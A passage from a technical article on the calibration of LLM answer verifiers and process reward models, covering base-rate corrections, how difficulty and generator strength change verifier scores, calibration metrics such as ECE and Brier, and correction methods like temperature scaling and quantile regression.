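P(Y = 1 | S = s) / P(Y = 0 | S = s) = b/(1 − b) × P(S = s | Y = 1) / P(S = s | Y = 0).

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, which is 4 in the example (8% over 2%). It describes how the verifier scores correct and wrong answers, and the base rate doesn't enter into it. If it stays the same while the base rate moves from b to b′, then taking logarithms gives

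new log-odds = old log-odds + (log-odds of b′ − log-odds of b).

A score of 0.8 has log-odds of 1.39. Changing the base rate from 0.5 to 0.1 lowers its log-odds from 0 to −2.20. The corrected log-odds are therefore 1.39 − 2.20 = −0.81, which is a probability of 0.31, the same as in the count above.

Machine learning researchers call this situation label shift. Its assumption holds exactly for a classifier trained on equal numbers of correct and wrong solutions, if both were drawn at random from the generator's output. The formula then converts the classifier's scores to the generator's actual base rate, but the conversion depends on an accurate estimate of that rate. If the estimate is 0.1 and the true rate is 0.2, a score of 0.8 becomes 0.31 when it should become 0.5.

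The correction doesn't affect best-of-n, but it can change how scores compare across problems if different kinds of problem need different shifts. A score of 0.8 on a hard problem, corrected to 0.31, ranks below an uncorrected 0.5 on an easier one.

Without the correction, a verifier that is calibrated on problems of middling difficulty will be overconfident on harder problems and underconfident on easier ones, provided that its scoring doesn't change. For example, if correct answers get a mean score of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3, each drop of 10 percentage points in the base rate lowers the overall mean score by only 0.05.

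### Harder problems change the scoring too

In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) report measurements that can be used to test that proviso. They had GPT-4o-mini solve problems from MATH, a set of competition problems graded from level 1 to 5, and asked DeepSeek-Chat to rate each solution from 0.00 to 1.00. The overall means and the last row of the table are calculated from their other figures.

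| | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| Mean score of correct answers | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| Mean score of wrong answers | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mean score of all answers | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| AUC | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Brier score | 0.089 | 0.128 | 0.203 |
| Brier score if every answer got the base rate | 0.072 | 0.143 | 0.250 |

DeepSeek-Chat's mean score on level 5 answers was 0.44, and 48% of those answers were correct. The mean would have been 0.60 if it had scored them the way it scored level 2 answers, but it gave lower scores to both correct and incorrect answers at level 5, with the largest drop for correct ones. Its scores are slightly too low on average at every level. A correction that assumed only the base rate had changed would subtract 2.55 from the log-odds of every level 5 score, making scores that are already slightly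 low much lower.

The verifier discriminates less well on harder problems, with its AUC falling from 0.88 to 0.74. Its Brier score also rises with difficulty, but comparing Brier scores across levels is misleading because the uncertainty term b(1 − b) differs so much. The verifier has its lowest Brier score on level 2, but a constant score equal to the base rate would do better there. On level 5 the verifier does better than the constant.

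In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied, on a much larger scale, how problem difficulty affects verifiers. They used GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. Each of the 15 models served as both generator and verifier. The 12 benchmarks supplied 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 college-level knowledge questions and 901 problems that require reasoning over text. Each model attempted each problem 64 times. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the share of correct attempts, averaged over all 15 generators so that it wouldn't depend on the strengths of any one model.

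The verifiers then judged eight attempts per problem from each generator, four correct and four wrong where possible. They wrote out their reasoning and ended with a verdict of correct or incorrect. Balancing the attempts changes the base rate but doesn't distort the true positive rate or the true negative rate, because the first is calculated only from correct attempts and the second only from wrong ones.

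As problems got harder, the verifiers' true positive rate fell steadily in every model family and all three subject areas, while their true negative rate showed no consistent trend. So on hard problems, verifiers typically fail by rejecting correct answers.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues attribute this to verifiers' tendency to solve the problem themselves and compare results. In one case, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The probability that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls in Bob's bag share a colour and returning either one works. Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, got this right, but GPT-4o, as verifier, calculated 1/5 and rejected the answer.

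To see how common this is, they had GPT-4.1-mini read GPT-4o's verifications of 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level. The share of false rejections in which GPT-4o had made a mistake in its own solution grew with difficulty, reaching 39.1% on hard problems. This leaves most of the false rejections on hard problems unexplained, and the figure depends on how well GPT-4.1-mini spots such mistakes.

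A verifier that solves the problem itself and compares answers can do worse than chance on multiple-choice questions. Suppose a question has three options and the verifier always settles on a wrong one. It will reject every correct answer and accept only wrong answers that match its own. Zhou, Xu and colleagues give this as the reason verifiers did worse than chance on the hardest text-reasoning problems. Shifting the log-odds doesn't help, because acceptance now indicates a wrong answer and a shift doesn't change the order of the scores.

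Verifiers still recognise fewer correct answers on harder problems when they reason more before the verdict. This was true of two Qwen3 models in thinking mode, with 8 and 32 billion parameters, which, unlike the other verifiers, also caught fewer wrong answers on harder problems. The true positive rate also fell with difficulty for a much larger verifier, Qwen3-235B, and under two alternative prompts.

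On hard problems, a stronger model is not always a much better verifier. On mathematics problems that the generators solved 20% to 30% of the time, Qwen3-32B could solve about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%. Yet they were nearly equal as verifiers, and the average of the true positive and true negative rates was about 0.7 for each. Zhou, Xu and colleagues suggest that a model has to be quite good at solving a class of problems before further improvement at solving them improves its verdicts.

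### Stronger generators make less obvious mistakes

The generator mainly affects the true negative rate. Zhou, Xu and colleagues paired every verifier in their study with every generator and found that this rate dropped substantially as the generators got stronger, while the true positive rate rose a little. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B as the verifier rejected 68% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers but only 17% of Qwen3-32B's.

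Differences in the problems don't explain this, because the comparison includes only problems on which every generator produced at least one wrong answer. The generators seem to make different kinds of mistakes. One problem asks for the probability that two numbers, each chosen at random from the first six primes, have an even sum. Llama-3.1-8B correctly stated that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case among the even sums and concluded that the sum is always even. A verifier can reject this solution because it contradicts itself, without any insight into the problem. A strong generator is more likely to miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong result.

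GPT-4.1-mini checked 98,782 wrong answers for self-contradictions, errors in basic mathematics and missing final answers. It found fewer of these in answers from stronger generators, which supports this account.

The fall from 0.68 to 0.17 may also be partly due to model family, since the verifier and the stronger generator are both Qwen models and could share blind spots. Zhou, Xu and colleagues cite concurrent work that found verification across model families particularly effective. But model family can't explain the general trend, which appeared in nearly all the verifiers.

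What this does to a verdict follows from the true positive rate T, the false positive rate F and the base rate b:

P(correct | accepted) = bT / (bT + (1 − b)F).

Assume a true positive rate of 0.95 and a base rate of 0.5 for both generators.

| | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| True negative rate | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Accepted answers that are correct | 75% | 53% |
| Rejected answers that are correct | 7% | 23% |

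With Qwen3-32B as the generator, an accepted answer is barely more likely to be correct than one picked at random, and a rejection is weaker evidence of an error than it is with Llama-3.1-8B. Suppose the verifier reports 0.75 for an acceptance and 0.07 for a rejection, which is calibrated for Llama-3.1-8B. Recalibrating these scores for Qwen3-32B would require lowering the log-odds by 0.95 for an acceptance and raising them by 1.39 for a rejection. No single shift can do both, and the base-rate formula would give a shift of zero because the base rate is 0.5 for both generators.

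Qwen3-32B is right more often than Llama-3.1-8B, and this can hide the problem. If its base rate is 0.9, 91% of the answers that the verifier accepts are correct, up from 75% with Llama-3.1-8B. But 90% of Qwen3-32B's answers were correct before verification, so the verifier adds about one percentage point, compared with 25 for the weaker generator. Had the true negative rate stayed at 0.68, 96% of the accepted answers would have been correct. Its fall therefore more than doubled the share of mistakes among accepted answers, from 4% to 9%.

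Similarly, on 181 fairly easy mathematics problems that Zhou, Xu and colleagues used to test filtering, 93.8% of Qwen3-4B's answers were correct, compared with 95.4% of those that GPT-4o accepted. Filtering helped weaker generators much more on these problems. Gemma2-9B started 10.3 points behind Gemma2-27B but was only 2.5 points behind after GPT-4o filtered both models' answers. A developer who changes generators should therefore measure the verifier's true positive and true negative rates again, or at least compare the accuracy of accepted answers with the new base rate.

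### Process reward models overestimate success

All these verdicts are on finished answers. For unfinished solutions, Park and colleagues measured how far the scores of an open PRM, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, were from the actual chances of success. They took eight solutions per problem from each of six generators. At each step of each solution, they had the same generator write eight continuations and compared the PRM's score with the share that reached the right answer.

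The problems came from MATH500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, and from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, which are much harder. The table shows results for the PRM before any correction. "Accuracy" is the share of single attempts that succeed. "Too high" is the share of the mean squared error that comes from overestimates. It is calculated from the two versions of the Brier score that Park and colleagues report, one of which counts only overestimates. R1-Llama-8B and R1-Qwen-7B are smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its reasoning model R1.

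| Generator | MATH500 accuracy | ECE | Too high | AIME accuracy | ECE | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.279 | 92% | 0.4% | 0.236 | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.237 | 87% | 2.7% | 0.284 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.155 | 85% | 9.3% | 0.401 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.098 | 84% | 8.9% | 0.355 | 97% |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.131 | 71% | 7.8% | 0.476 | 97% |
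| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.110 | 71% | 14.1% | 0.508 | 97% |

The PRM's scores are too high for every generator on both sets of problems. On AIME, the Brier scores range from 0.19 to 0.41. The targets are noisy because each is estimated from eight continuations, but this noise can add at most about 0.03 to a Brier score.

On MATH500, errors are larger for generators that succeed less often, which is roughly what a change in the base rate would produce. Park and colleagues summarise their results as overestimation that gets worse for weaker models and harder problems. Their AIME figures don't fit the part about weaker models, because R1-Qwen-7B has the largest error and the highest accuracy of the six models, while Llama-3.2-1B has the smallest error and almost never succeeds.

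A rough calculation suggests why. When nearly all the errors are overestimates, the ECE is close to the mean score minus the mean success rate. Using single-attempt accuracy as a stand-in for the success rate, the PRM must have given partial solutions a mean score of about 0.24 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.65 for R1-Qwen-7B. It evidently gave the weakest model's work low scores because the work was poor. R1-Qwen-7B's work probably looked much better without being much more likely to lead to the right answer, which would match what Zhou, Xu and colleagues found for finished answers. The R1 models also write long solutions in a distinctive style, which the PRM may score inaccurately.

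Part of the gap may also come from what the PRM learned to predict. Park and colleagues describe its training labels as a mixture of human and automated judgements, filtered for agreement. A PRM trained on such labels might give a high score to any partial solution with no mistakes so far. On an AIME problem, a generator can easily write five correct steps and still have little chance of solving the problem. The score would then reasonably reflect whether the steps are correct but overestimate the chance of success.

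The size of the calibration error also depends on the PRM. Math-Shepherd, an older PRM with fully automated labels, behaved much like the Qwen PRM. ReasonEval-7B was better calibrated from the start but worked poorly for selecting answers. For R1-Qwen-7B on MATH500, best-of-64 with ReasonEval was right 62.8% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt and 86.4% for best-of-64 with the badly calibrated Qwen PRM.

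*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) also starts from the observation that PRMs are often poorly calibrated and overestimate success. The two papers share an author, Greenewald, and use the same kinds of problems, so this is not fully independent confirmation.

### A PRM's own error and a change of generator

Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split a PRM's error into two parts. Let r be the score of a partial solution. Let q₁ be the chance of success if the model that produced the training labels continues from there, and q₂ the chance if the model now in use continues. Then

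r − q₂ = (r − q₁) + (q₁ − q₂).

The first bracket is the PRM's error relative to the model it learned from. The second bracket is the mismatch between the two models, which would remain even if the PRM had learned its labels perfectly.

A strong generator finishes the partial solution to Tim's problem correctly 99% of the time, and a weak one 60% of the time. If the PRM was trained on labels from the strong generator but is now used with the weak one, a score of 0.95 is an overestimate of 0.35. The PRM's own error contributes −0.04 to this total, and the mismatch between generators contributes 0.39. More training on the same labels would bring the score closer to 0.99 and make the overestimate slightly larger.

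The mismatch also varies within a single solution. Once the text reaches "so he saves 60 − 26 =", both models will almost certainly write 34, so the mismatch is close to zero. A constant shift that suits the early steps would be far too large for the late ones. The sign can also vary, because the PRM's scores would be too low for a generator stronger than the one used to produce the labels.

To show each part separately, Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems with images, starting from the 8-billion-parameter model InternVL3-8B. They first compared its scores with held-out labels from its training dataset, so there was no mismatch. The errors were spread around zero on familiar kinds of problem, but were substantially larger on geometry problems from a source left out of training. They then had a weaker model, InternVL2.5-2B, continue the solutions 16 times from each point. The scores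 were now too high on average even for a familiar kind of problem, and more so on MathVision, a harder set that the PRM hadn't trained on.

The result on familiar problems is good evidence that mismatch causes overestimation. The MathVision result is harder to interpret because the problems and the generator both changed. In a separate evaluation, with InternVL3-8B writing the continuations, a standard PRM had an ECE of 0.32 on MathVision, and 95% of its squared error came from overestimates. So a PRM's scores can be far too high on unfamiliar problems even when the generator is the same size as the PRM. The AIME results for R1-Qwen-7B suggest the same, because the most accurate of the six generators is unlikely to be the one most affected by being weaker than the model behind the labels.

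Some of a PRM's own error comes from its training labels. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* points out that developers usually estimate the chance of success from a small number of continuations, then train on that estimate as if it were exact. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, the estimate has a standard deviation of 18 percentage points, and labels of 25% and 75% each come up about 11% of the time. This noise is unbiased, and averaging over many examples reduces its effect.

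Other label errors are systematic. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) argues that labels from sampled continuations inevitably contain errors that depend on the model that wrote the continuations. A strong model may recover from a wrong step and reach the right answer, so the step is labeled correct, while a weak model may fail after a correct step, so the step is labeled wrong. These are errors if the label is meant to show whether the step is correct. If it is meant to show that model's chance of success, the same labels are right, but they become unreliable when a different model continues from the step.

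### Newer verifiers and other kinds of task

Most of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025, and their error rates won't carry over to current verifiers. The mechanisms probably will, since a problem is hard only relative to the models working on it. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report figures for a more recent verifier, which their company built on Qwen3.8-27B. It reads an answer and returns a probability without writing out any reasoning. They adjusted its scores using 1,024 answers that four other models gave to MATH problems, of which 36% were correct answers. They then used the verifier to score answers from a small generator, Qwen3-1.7B, during its training.

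On a set of 5,584 problems, most of which the generator solved at least half the time, the mean score stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy. On the 1,758 hardest of them, the mean score was 0.28 and the accuracy was 0.17. A change in the base rate would be expected to produce this slight underconfidence on easier problems and overconfidence on harder ones. Agnihotri and Kapoor attribute the overconfidence to the adjustment not transferring to a set on which 83% of answers are wrong.

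The verifier's error rates on the hard problems show how much the base rate can matter. The verifier scored 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones above 0.5. At the generator's base rate of 0.17, about 58% of the answers scored above 0.5 are correct. If the base rate were 0.36, as in the data used for the adjustment, and the other two rates stayed the same, about 79% would be correct.

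The scoring may have changed too. The AUC was 0.89 on the hard problems, compared with 0.956 on the full set. But both figures are pooled across problems, and removing the easy problems would lower a pooled AUC even if the verifier were just as good at comparing answers to the same problem.

Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested the verifier on five kinds of task, with 1,024 answers each. The scores here are unadjusted.

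| | Base rate | ECE | Correct among answers scored above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (mathematics) | 0.36 | 0.084 | 87% of 128 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 0.48 | 0.096 | 94% of 224 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.50 | 0.086 | 91% of 197 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.39 | 0.118 | 76% of 49 |
| MBPP+ (code) | 0.60 | 0.162 | 74% of 487 |

Base rates can't explain the result for code. Code has the highest base rate of the five, so if the verifier scored code the way it scores mathematics, a larger share of high-scoring answers would be correct for code than for mathematics. Instead the share is 13 points lower, and nearly half of the code answers score above 0.9. Agnihotri and Kapoor point out that a model that reads a program without running it can't detect an unusual input on which the program fails a hidden test. For science, they suggest that the questions require knowledge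 that a model of this size lacks. The science figure comes from only 49 answers, so it could easily be off by ten points.

Difficulty can also change during a task with many steps. In a second experiment, Kiyani and colleagues had DeepSeek-Chat score single moves in small Sudoku puzzles, and the distribution of its scores changed as the board filled up. An agent working on a large codebase faces a longer task, in which difficulty changes less regularly.

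*SWE-RM* (2025) describes a verifier for such agents, a 30-billion-parameter model that scores their work without running the code. The paper argues that a verifier needs a high AUC and a low ECE as well as the ability to rank the best attempt first, especially when it supplies the rewards for training. Its experiments vary the ratio of successful to failed attempts in the verifier's training data and the mix of generators that produced them. The ratio sets the base rate built into the scores, and the mix of generators determines which kinds of mistake the verifier learns to recognise.

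## Measuring and correcting a verifier's calibration

Published calibration figures describe one verifier on one generator's answers to one set of problems. A developer who needs probabilities therefore has to measure calibration on their own data, which takes a few hundred to a few thousand labelled answers. They can then use part of the same data to correct the scores.

### Collecting and labelling answers

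The answers used to measure and correct calibration should come from the generator the application will use, with the same prompt, temperature and length limit, on problems like those users will pose. Another model, or the same model at a lower temperature, can have a different base rate of correct answers and make different mistakes. If the application will show the winning score of a best-of-n selection as a confidence, the data must also include answers selected that way, because selection changes calibration.

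Labelling programs make mistakes too. *Calibrated Reasoning* (Garg, Tekin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Math-Verify, a program that compares mathematical answers, returned "False" when it hit an internal error, as if the answer were wrong. Some multiple-choice questions in the paper's data asked for a letter, but the reference answer was the text of the option. If a labelling program marks 5% of correct answers as wrong, a verifier that rightly scores correct answers near 1 will look overconfident on those answers by about five percentage points. Reading some of the highest-scoring answers labelled "wrong" is a quick way to check for such errors.

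For a generative verifier, the score should be a probability and not a sampled yes or no. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) computes it from the next-token probabilities at the position of the verdict, adding up all the tokens that express each verdict:

score = P(yes tokens) / (P(yes tokens) + P(no tokens)).

Scores computed from verdict-token probabilities should be checked to confirm that the verdict tokens are the main candidates at the position where the verdict is read. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) describes an attempt to make a judge answer with a single letter. The most likely alternatives to the chosen letter were punctuation and sentence fragments, and the other verdict letters had log-probabilities between −24 and −30. Scores computed from such low probabilities are unlikely to be informative.

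The last step before any analysis is to split the data into a part for fitting a correction and a part for testing it. All the answers to one problem should go in the same part. If two answers to Tim's problem were in each part, a correction that reads the problem text could learn that this problem is easy, and it would then do better on the test than on new problems. Ma and colleagues split their data by question, with 80% of the questions for training.

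### Convenient wrong answers

When a strong generator makes few mistakes, wrong answers can be produced by changing a digit in a correct answer or borrowing the answer to another problem, but these can be easier to reject than the generator's own mistakes. A made-up answer of 7,000 to Tim's problem is easy to reject, but 42 is much harder because it follows from a plausible misreading.

The difference can be large enough to make a developer choose the wrong verifier. In *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, Weng and Huang (2026) gave four models pairs of statements about 400 videos and asked which was true. For a question about the state of some jars when a cell phone first appears, the true statement was that the jars are partly hidden. One kind of false statement denied the event ("the phone never appears"), and another changed the detail ("the jars are fully visible"). Each model answered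 both directly and after written reasoning, which made eight candidate verifiers.

| | Best verifier on denied events | Best verifier on changed details |
|---|---|---|
| Usual choice | InternVL3.5-38B, answering directly | Qwen3-VL-32B, answering directly |
| Accuracy on denied events | 81.9% | 55.8% |
| Accuracy on changed details | 54.1% | 63.0% |

Guessing gives 50% accuracy, so the verifier that did best on denied events was barely useful for changed details. The 8.9-point difference in the last row has a 95% interval of 2.5 to 15.3 points. When Weng and Huang removed the video, InternVL's accuracy on denied events fell only from 86.5% to 74.6%, so the model could reject most of these statements from their wording alone.

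They also hand-labelled 100 wrong answers from a real generator, of which 73 got the content wrong, 3 denied the event and 24 had other errors. When each verifier picked the best of five answers from that generator, Qwen's pick was right about 53% of the time and InternVL's about 48%, compared with 44% for a single answer.

The study measured accuracy, but easy wrong answers also distort measurements of calibration. Suppose half of all answers are correct and a verifier scores 30% of the correct ones at 0.9. If it also gives that score to 10% of the generator's own mistakes, 75% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct. If it gives that score to only 1% of made-up mistakes, a test that used those instead would find that 97% of the answers scored 0.9 are correct.

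### The reliability diagram and the numbers to report

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct answers in each score bin against the bin's mean score. A calibrated verifier's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) points out that the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin contains, so a histogram of the scores should accompany it.

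The table is an invented example with 1,000 answers, four for each of 250 problems. For simplicity, every answer in a bin has the bin's mean score.

| Score bin | Answers | Mean score | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.2 | 300 | 0.05 | 0.19 | −0.14 |
| 0.2–0.4 | 100 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.4–0.6 | 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8–1 | 400 | 0.95 | 0.81 | +0.14 |

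The signed error is the mean score minus the accuracy, and it shows whether the scores are too high or too low on average. Here it is only 0.014, because low scores are too low and high scores are too high, so the gaps partly cancel. The ECE, which ignores the direction of each gap, is 0.118. An ECE much larger than the signed error indicates this kind of cancellation, while one of about the same size means that nearly all the gaps go the same way.

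The Brier score is 0.196, of which miscalibration contributes only 0.016. Perfect recalibration would lower the score to about 0.18, and further improvement would require better discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. The within-problem AUC should appear alongside these figures because they don't measure how well the verifier ranks answers to the same problem.

All four numbers are worth reporting separately for each generator and each level of difficulty. The measure of difficulty has to come from data other than the test answers, such as a benchmark's own levels or other models' attempts. If a developer instead groups problems by how many of their four test answers were correct, even a perfectly calibrated verifier will look badly miscalibrated. Suppose the generator has a 50% chance of solving each problem and the verifier always gives a score of 0.5. On one problem in sixteen,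 all four answers will be wrong by chance. Among those problems, the scores will look 50 percentage points too high.

### How much of the error is noise

Even a perfectly calibrated verifier has an ECE above zero on a finite sample. If a bin has n answers and each has a chance q of being correct, the share correct has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)/n), and the average absolute gap is about 0.8 times that. With 100 answers and q near 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.05 and the average gap is 0.04. Ten such bins give an ECE of about 0.04, because the ECE averages absolute gaps, which can't cancel. With N answers across M bins, sampling noise contributes at most about 0.4 × √(M/N), so halving it takes four times as many answers.

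If the 1,000 answers in the table were independent, noise alone would produce an ECE of about 0.02, far less than the 0.118 observed. But answers to the same problem tend to be right or wrong together. If all four answers to each problem always shared a score and an outcome, there would be only 250 independent results and the noise would double. To get error bars that account for this dependence, the developer can resample whole problems with replacement, keep all the answers to each, and recompute every metric.

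A simulation can estimate the noise in the ECE for any set of scores. It keeps the scores fixed, draws each outcome at random with the score as the probability of "correct", computes the ECE, and repeats this a few hundred times. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) uses simulations with a known true error to show that the binned ECE can be too high or too low in finite samples, and that more bins don't always help. Narrow bins contain too few answers, although errors can cancel out within bins that are too wide.

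*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data to decide the direction of each error. In the simplest case, the developer fits a correction on one part of the data and uses it to judge whether each score in the other part is too high or too low. The estimate is the average of (score − outcome) where the correction lowers the score and (outcome − score) where it raises it. For a calibrated verifier, the estimate is zero on average. If every direction is right, the estimate equals the true error on average, and a poor correction can only lower that average.

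### Four ways to correct the scores

Guo and colleagues offer an explanation of why training with cross-entropy often produces overconfident probabilities, even though it should reward accurate ones. Once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, further training can still reduce the loss by making its scores more extreme. On new data, accuracy may keep improving while the probabilities get worse. The remedy is to fit a function that maps the scores to better probabilities, without changing the network.

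Temperature scaling divides the log-odds z by a single number T:

corrected score = σ(z/T).

Temperature scaling divides a score's log-odds by a constant T, which the developer finds by minimising cross-entropy on the labelled answers. A score of 0.95 has log-odds of 2.94. With T = 2 this becomes 1.47, a probability of 0.81. The same T turns 0.05 into 0.19, 0.70 into 0.60 and 0.30 into 0.40, so it corrects the invented example almost perfectly. Temperature scaling can fix scores that are too extreme, or not extreme enough, but it can't fix scores that are all too high, because a score of 0.5 always stays at 0.5. If answers scored 0.95 are correct 31% of the time, no positive T will bring their score below 0.5. T = 2 would also raise a score of 0.3 that was already too high.

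Platt scaling adds a shift:

corrected score = σ(az + b).

When a = 1, Platt scaling is the base-rate correction with b learned from the data. Platt scaling can therefore correct both scores that are too extreme and scores that are too high throughout. For example, when a = 0.5 and b = −1, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.62.

Histogram binning replaces each score with the share of correct answers in its bin. It can correct any pattern of errors, but each bin needs enough answers of its own. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and chooses the steps from the data. Its usual algorithm sorts the answers by score, treats each as its own group, and merges neighbouring groups whenever the lower-scoring group has the higher share correct. For example, if four answers have scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and only the second and fourth are correct, the middle two merge and the corrected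 scores are 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. The 0 and the 1 are each based on one answer, which shows how easily isotonic regression can overfit a small sample.

| Method | Numbers to fit | Rough data needs | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 1 | A few hundred answers | None |
| Platt scaling | 2 | A few hundred answers | None if a is positive |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | About 100 answers per bin | Creates ties and can reverse neighbouring bins |
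| Isotonic regression | One per step | A thousand answers or more | Creates ties but never reverses the order |

Reversals are common in histogram binning. If two neighbouring bins have true success rates of 78% and 82%, with 100 answers in each, the lower bin will have the higher measured success rate about a quarter of the time. An application that both selects answers and reports probabilities can avoid ties and reversals by ranking with the raw score and reporting the corrected one.

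Guo and colleagues found that temperature scaling worked best or nearly best on most datasets in their experiments on image and text classifiers. It reduced one image classifier's ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%, compared with 2.7% for histogram binning and 5.0% for isotonic regression. They assumed that the fitting and test data came from the same distribution, and their networks were miscalibrated in a simple way that one parameter could describe. Verifiers often don't meet one or both of these conditions.

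### Quantile regression for process reward models

To correct a PRM, a developer needs data on how often the generator finishes partial solutions correctly. Park and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH training set and eight continuations from each step, as in their measurements. They used the share p̃ of continuations that reached the right answer as the target. At 20 steps per solution, this requires 640,000 continuations per generator, though those from late steps are short.

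They then fine-tuned the PRM to predict quantiles of the success probability. Two partial solutions can look equally promising to a PRM when one has a 20% chance of success and the other 80%. A single prediction for both would be 0.5, while a quantile prediction describes the range. Park and colleagues replaced the PRM's output layer with one that gives the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, and trained it along with small low-rank updates to some other layers. For the quantile at level β, a prediction r incurs the loss

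β × max(0, p̃ − r) + (1 − β) × max(0, r − p̃).

With β = 0.1, a prediction that is 0.1 too high has a loss of 0.09, and one that is 0.1 too low has a loss of 0.01. Raising the prediction r slightly increases the loss at rate 1 − β for each target below r and decreases it at rate β for each target above r. The two effects balance when a fraction β of the targets lies below r, which makes r the β-quantile.

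A low quantile is useful when overestimates do more harm than underestimates. In the example with chances of 20% and 80%, the 10% quantile is 0.2. A developer who uses 0.2 as the estimate for every solution will underestimate half of them but won't overestimate any. However, a low quantile isn't calibrated, because it is designed to be too low on average.

Noise in the targets lowers the 10% quantile further. If every one of these partial solutions had exactly a 50% chance of success, the 10% quantile of the true chances would be 0.5, but the 10% quantile of the shares observed in eight continuations would be 0.25. To separate this noise from the true chances, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* trains a PRM to predict a Beta distribution over the chance of success. The training loss depends on how likely the observed count, such as two successes out of eight, is under that distribution,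 so it accounts for the noise from having only eight continuations.

The table shows the ECE of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B before and after Park and colleagues' correction, using the median as the corrected score.

| Generator | MATH500, before | MATH500, after | AIME, before | AIME, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.279 | 0.094 | 0.236 | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.237 | 0.152 | 0.284 | 0.078 |
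| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.155 | 0.141 | 0.401 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.098 | 0.086 | 0.355 | 0.098 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 0.131 | 0.091 | 0.476 | 0.076 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 0.110 | 0.086 | 0.508 | 0.069 |

The improvement on AIME is large even though the training problems came from MATH, but some of it is easy to achieve. Llama-3.2-1B solves 0.4% of AIME problems, so a PRM that always returned 0 would also have an ECE of about 0.004. For R1-Qwen-7B, which solves 14%, always returning 0 would give an ECE of about 0.14, and the corrected PRM does better than that, at 0.069.

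In a follow-up, Ma and colleagues got much weaker results from quantile regression. They trained only a linear layer on the PRM's internal representations. For R1-Qwen-7B on AIME, the ECE fell from 0.77 to 0.43. Park and colleagues reported a starting ECE of 0.51 for the same PRM and generator, so the results aren't directly comparable, but an ECE of 0.43 is still large. The weaker results may come from not updating the PRM's other layers.

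Ma and colleagues also found that separately predicted quantiles can cross, with the 60% quantile falling below the 50% one. Their method, based on optimal transport, learns one increasing function for all quantiles, so they cannot cross. On AIME, it did far better than their quantile regression for Llama-3.2-1B (0.09 against 0.51) but about the same for R1-Qwen-7B (0.42). Correction can also do harm. When ReasonEval-7B scored Qwen2.5-7B's solutions to MATH500 problems, their method raised the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216.

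### Why one function fails on new problems

Park and colleagues compared their method with temperature scaling, histogram binning and isotonic regression. These three simpler methods often helped with weak generators such as Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances of success the PRM nearly always overestimates, but they typically failed on AIME. Qiao and colleagues ran a similar comparison on problems with images, fitting the three simpler methods on a held-out fifth of the training data. All three did worse than quantile regression on most metrics.

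The simple methods apply one transformation to all scores, so they can't correct for differences between types of problem. *Local Calibration* (2021) groups them with Platt scaling as global methods for this reason. Suppose partial solutions scored 0.9 succeed 85% of the time on MATH problems and 15% of the time on AIME problems. A global function fitted on MATH will turn 0.9 into 0.85, which is far too high for AIME. One fitted on an equal mix of both will turn it into 0.5, which is too low for MATH and too high for AIME.

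Temperature scaling also falls short on AIME because it cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below 0.5. The PRM's mean score for R1-Qwen-7B's partial solutions is about 0.65, but only 14% of that model's attempts succeed.

Park and colleagues' fine-tuned PRM takes the problem and the steps as input, so it can correct two partial solutions differently even if their original scores were the same. It can learn, for example, that a promising start to a hard problem often fails. This helps only if the signs of difficulty in the new problems resemble those in the training data, and Ma and colleagues list sensitivity to such changes as a limitation of their method. If the developer knows that only the base rate has changed, shifting the log-odds by a constant is a simpler correction.

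### Verifiers that reason before the verdict

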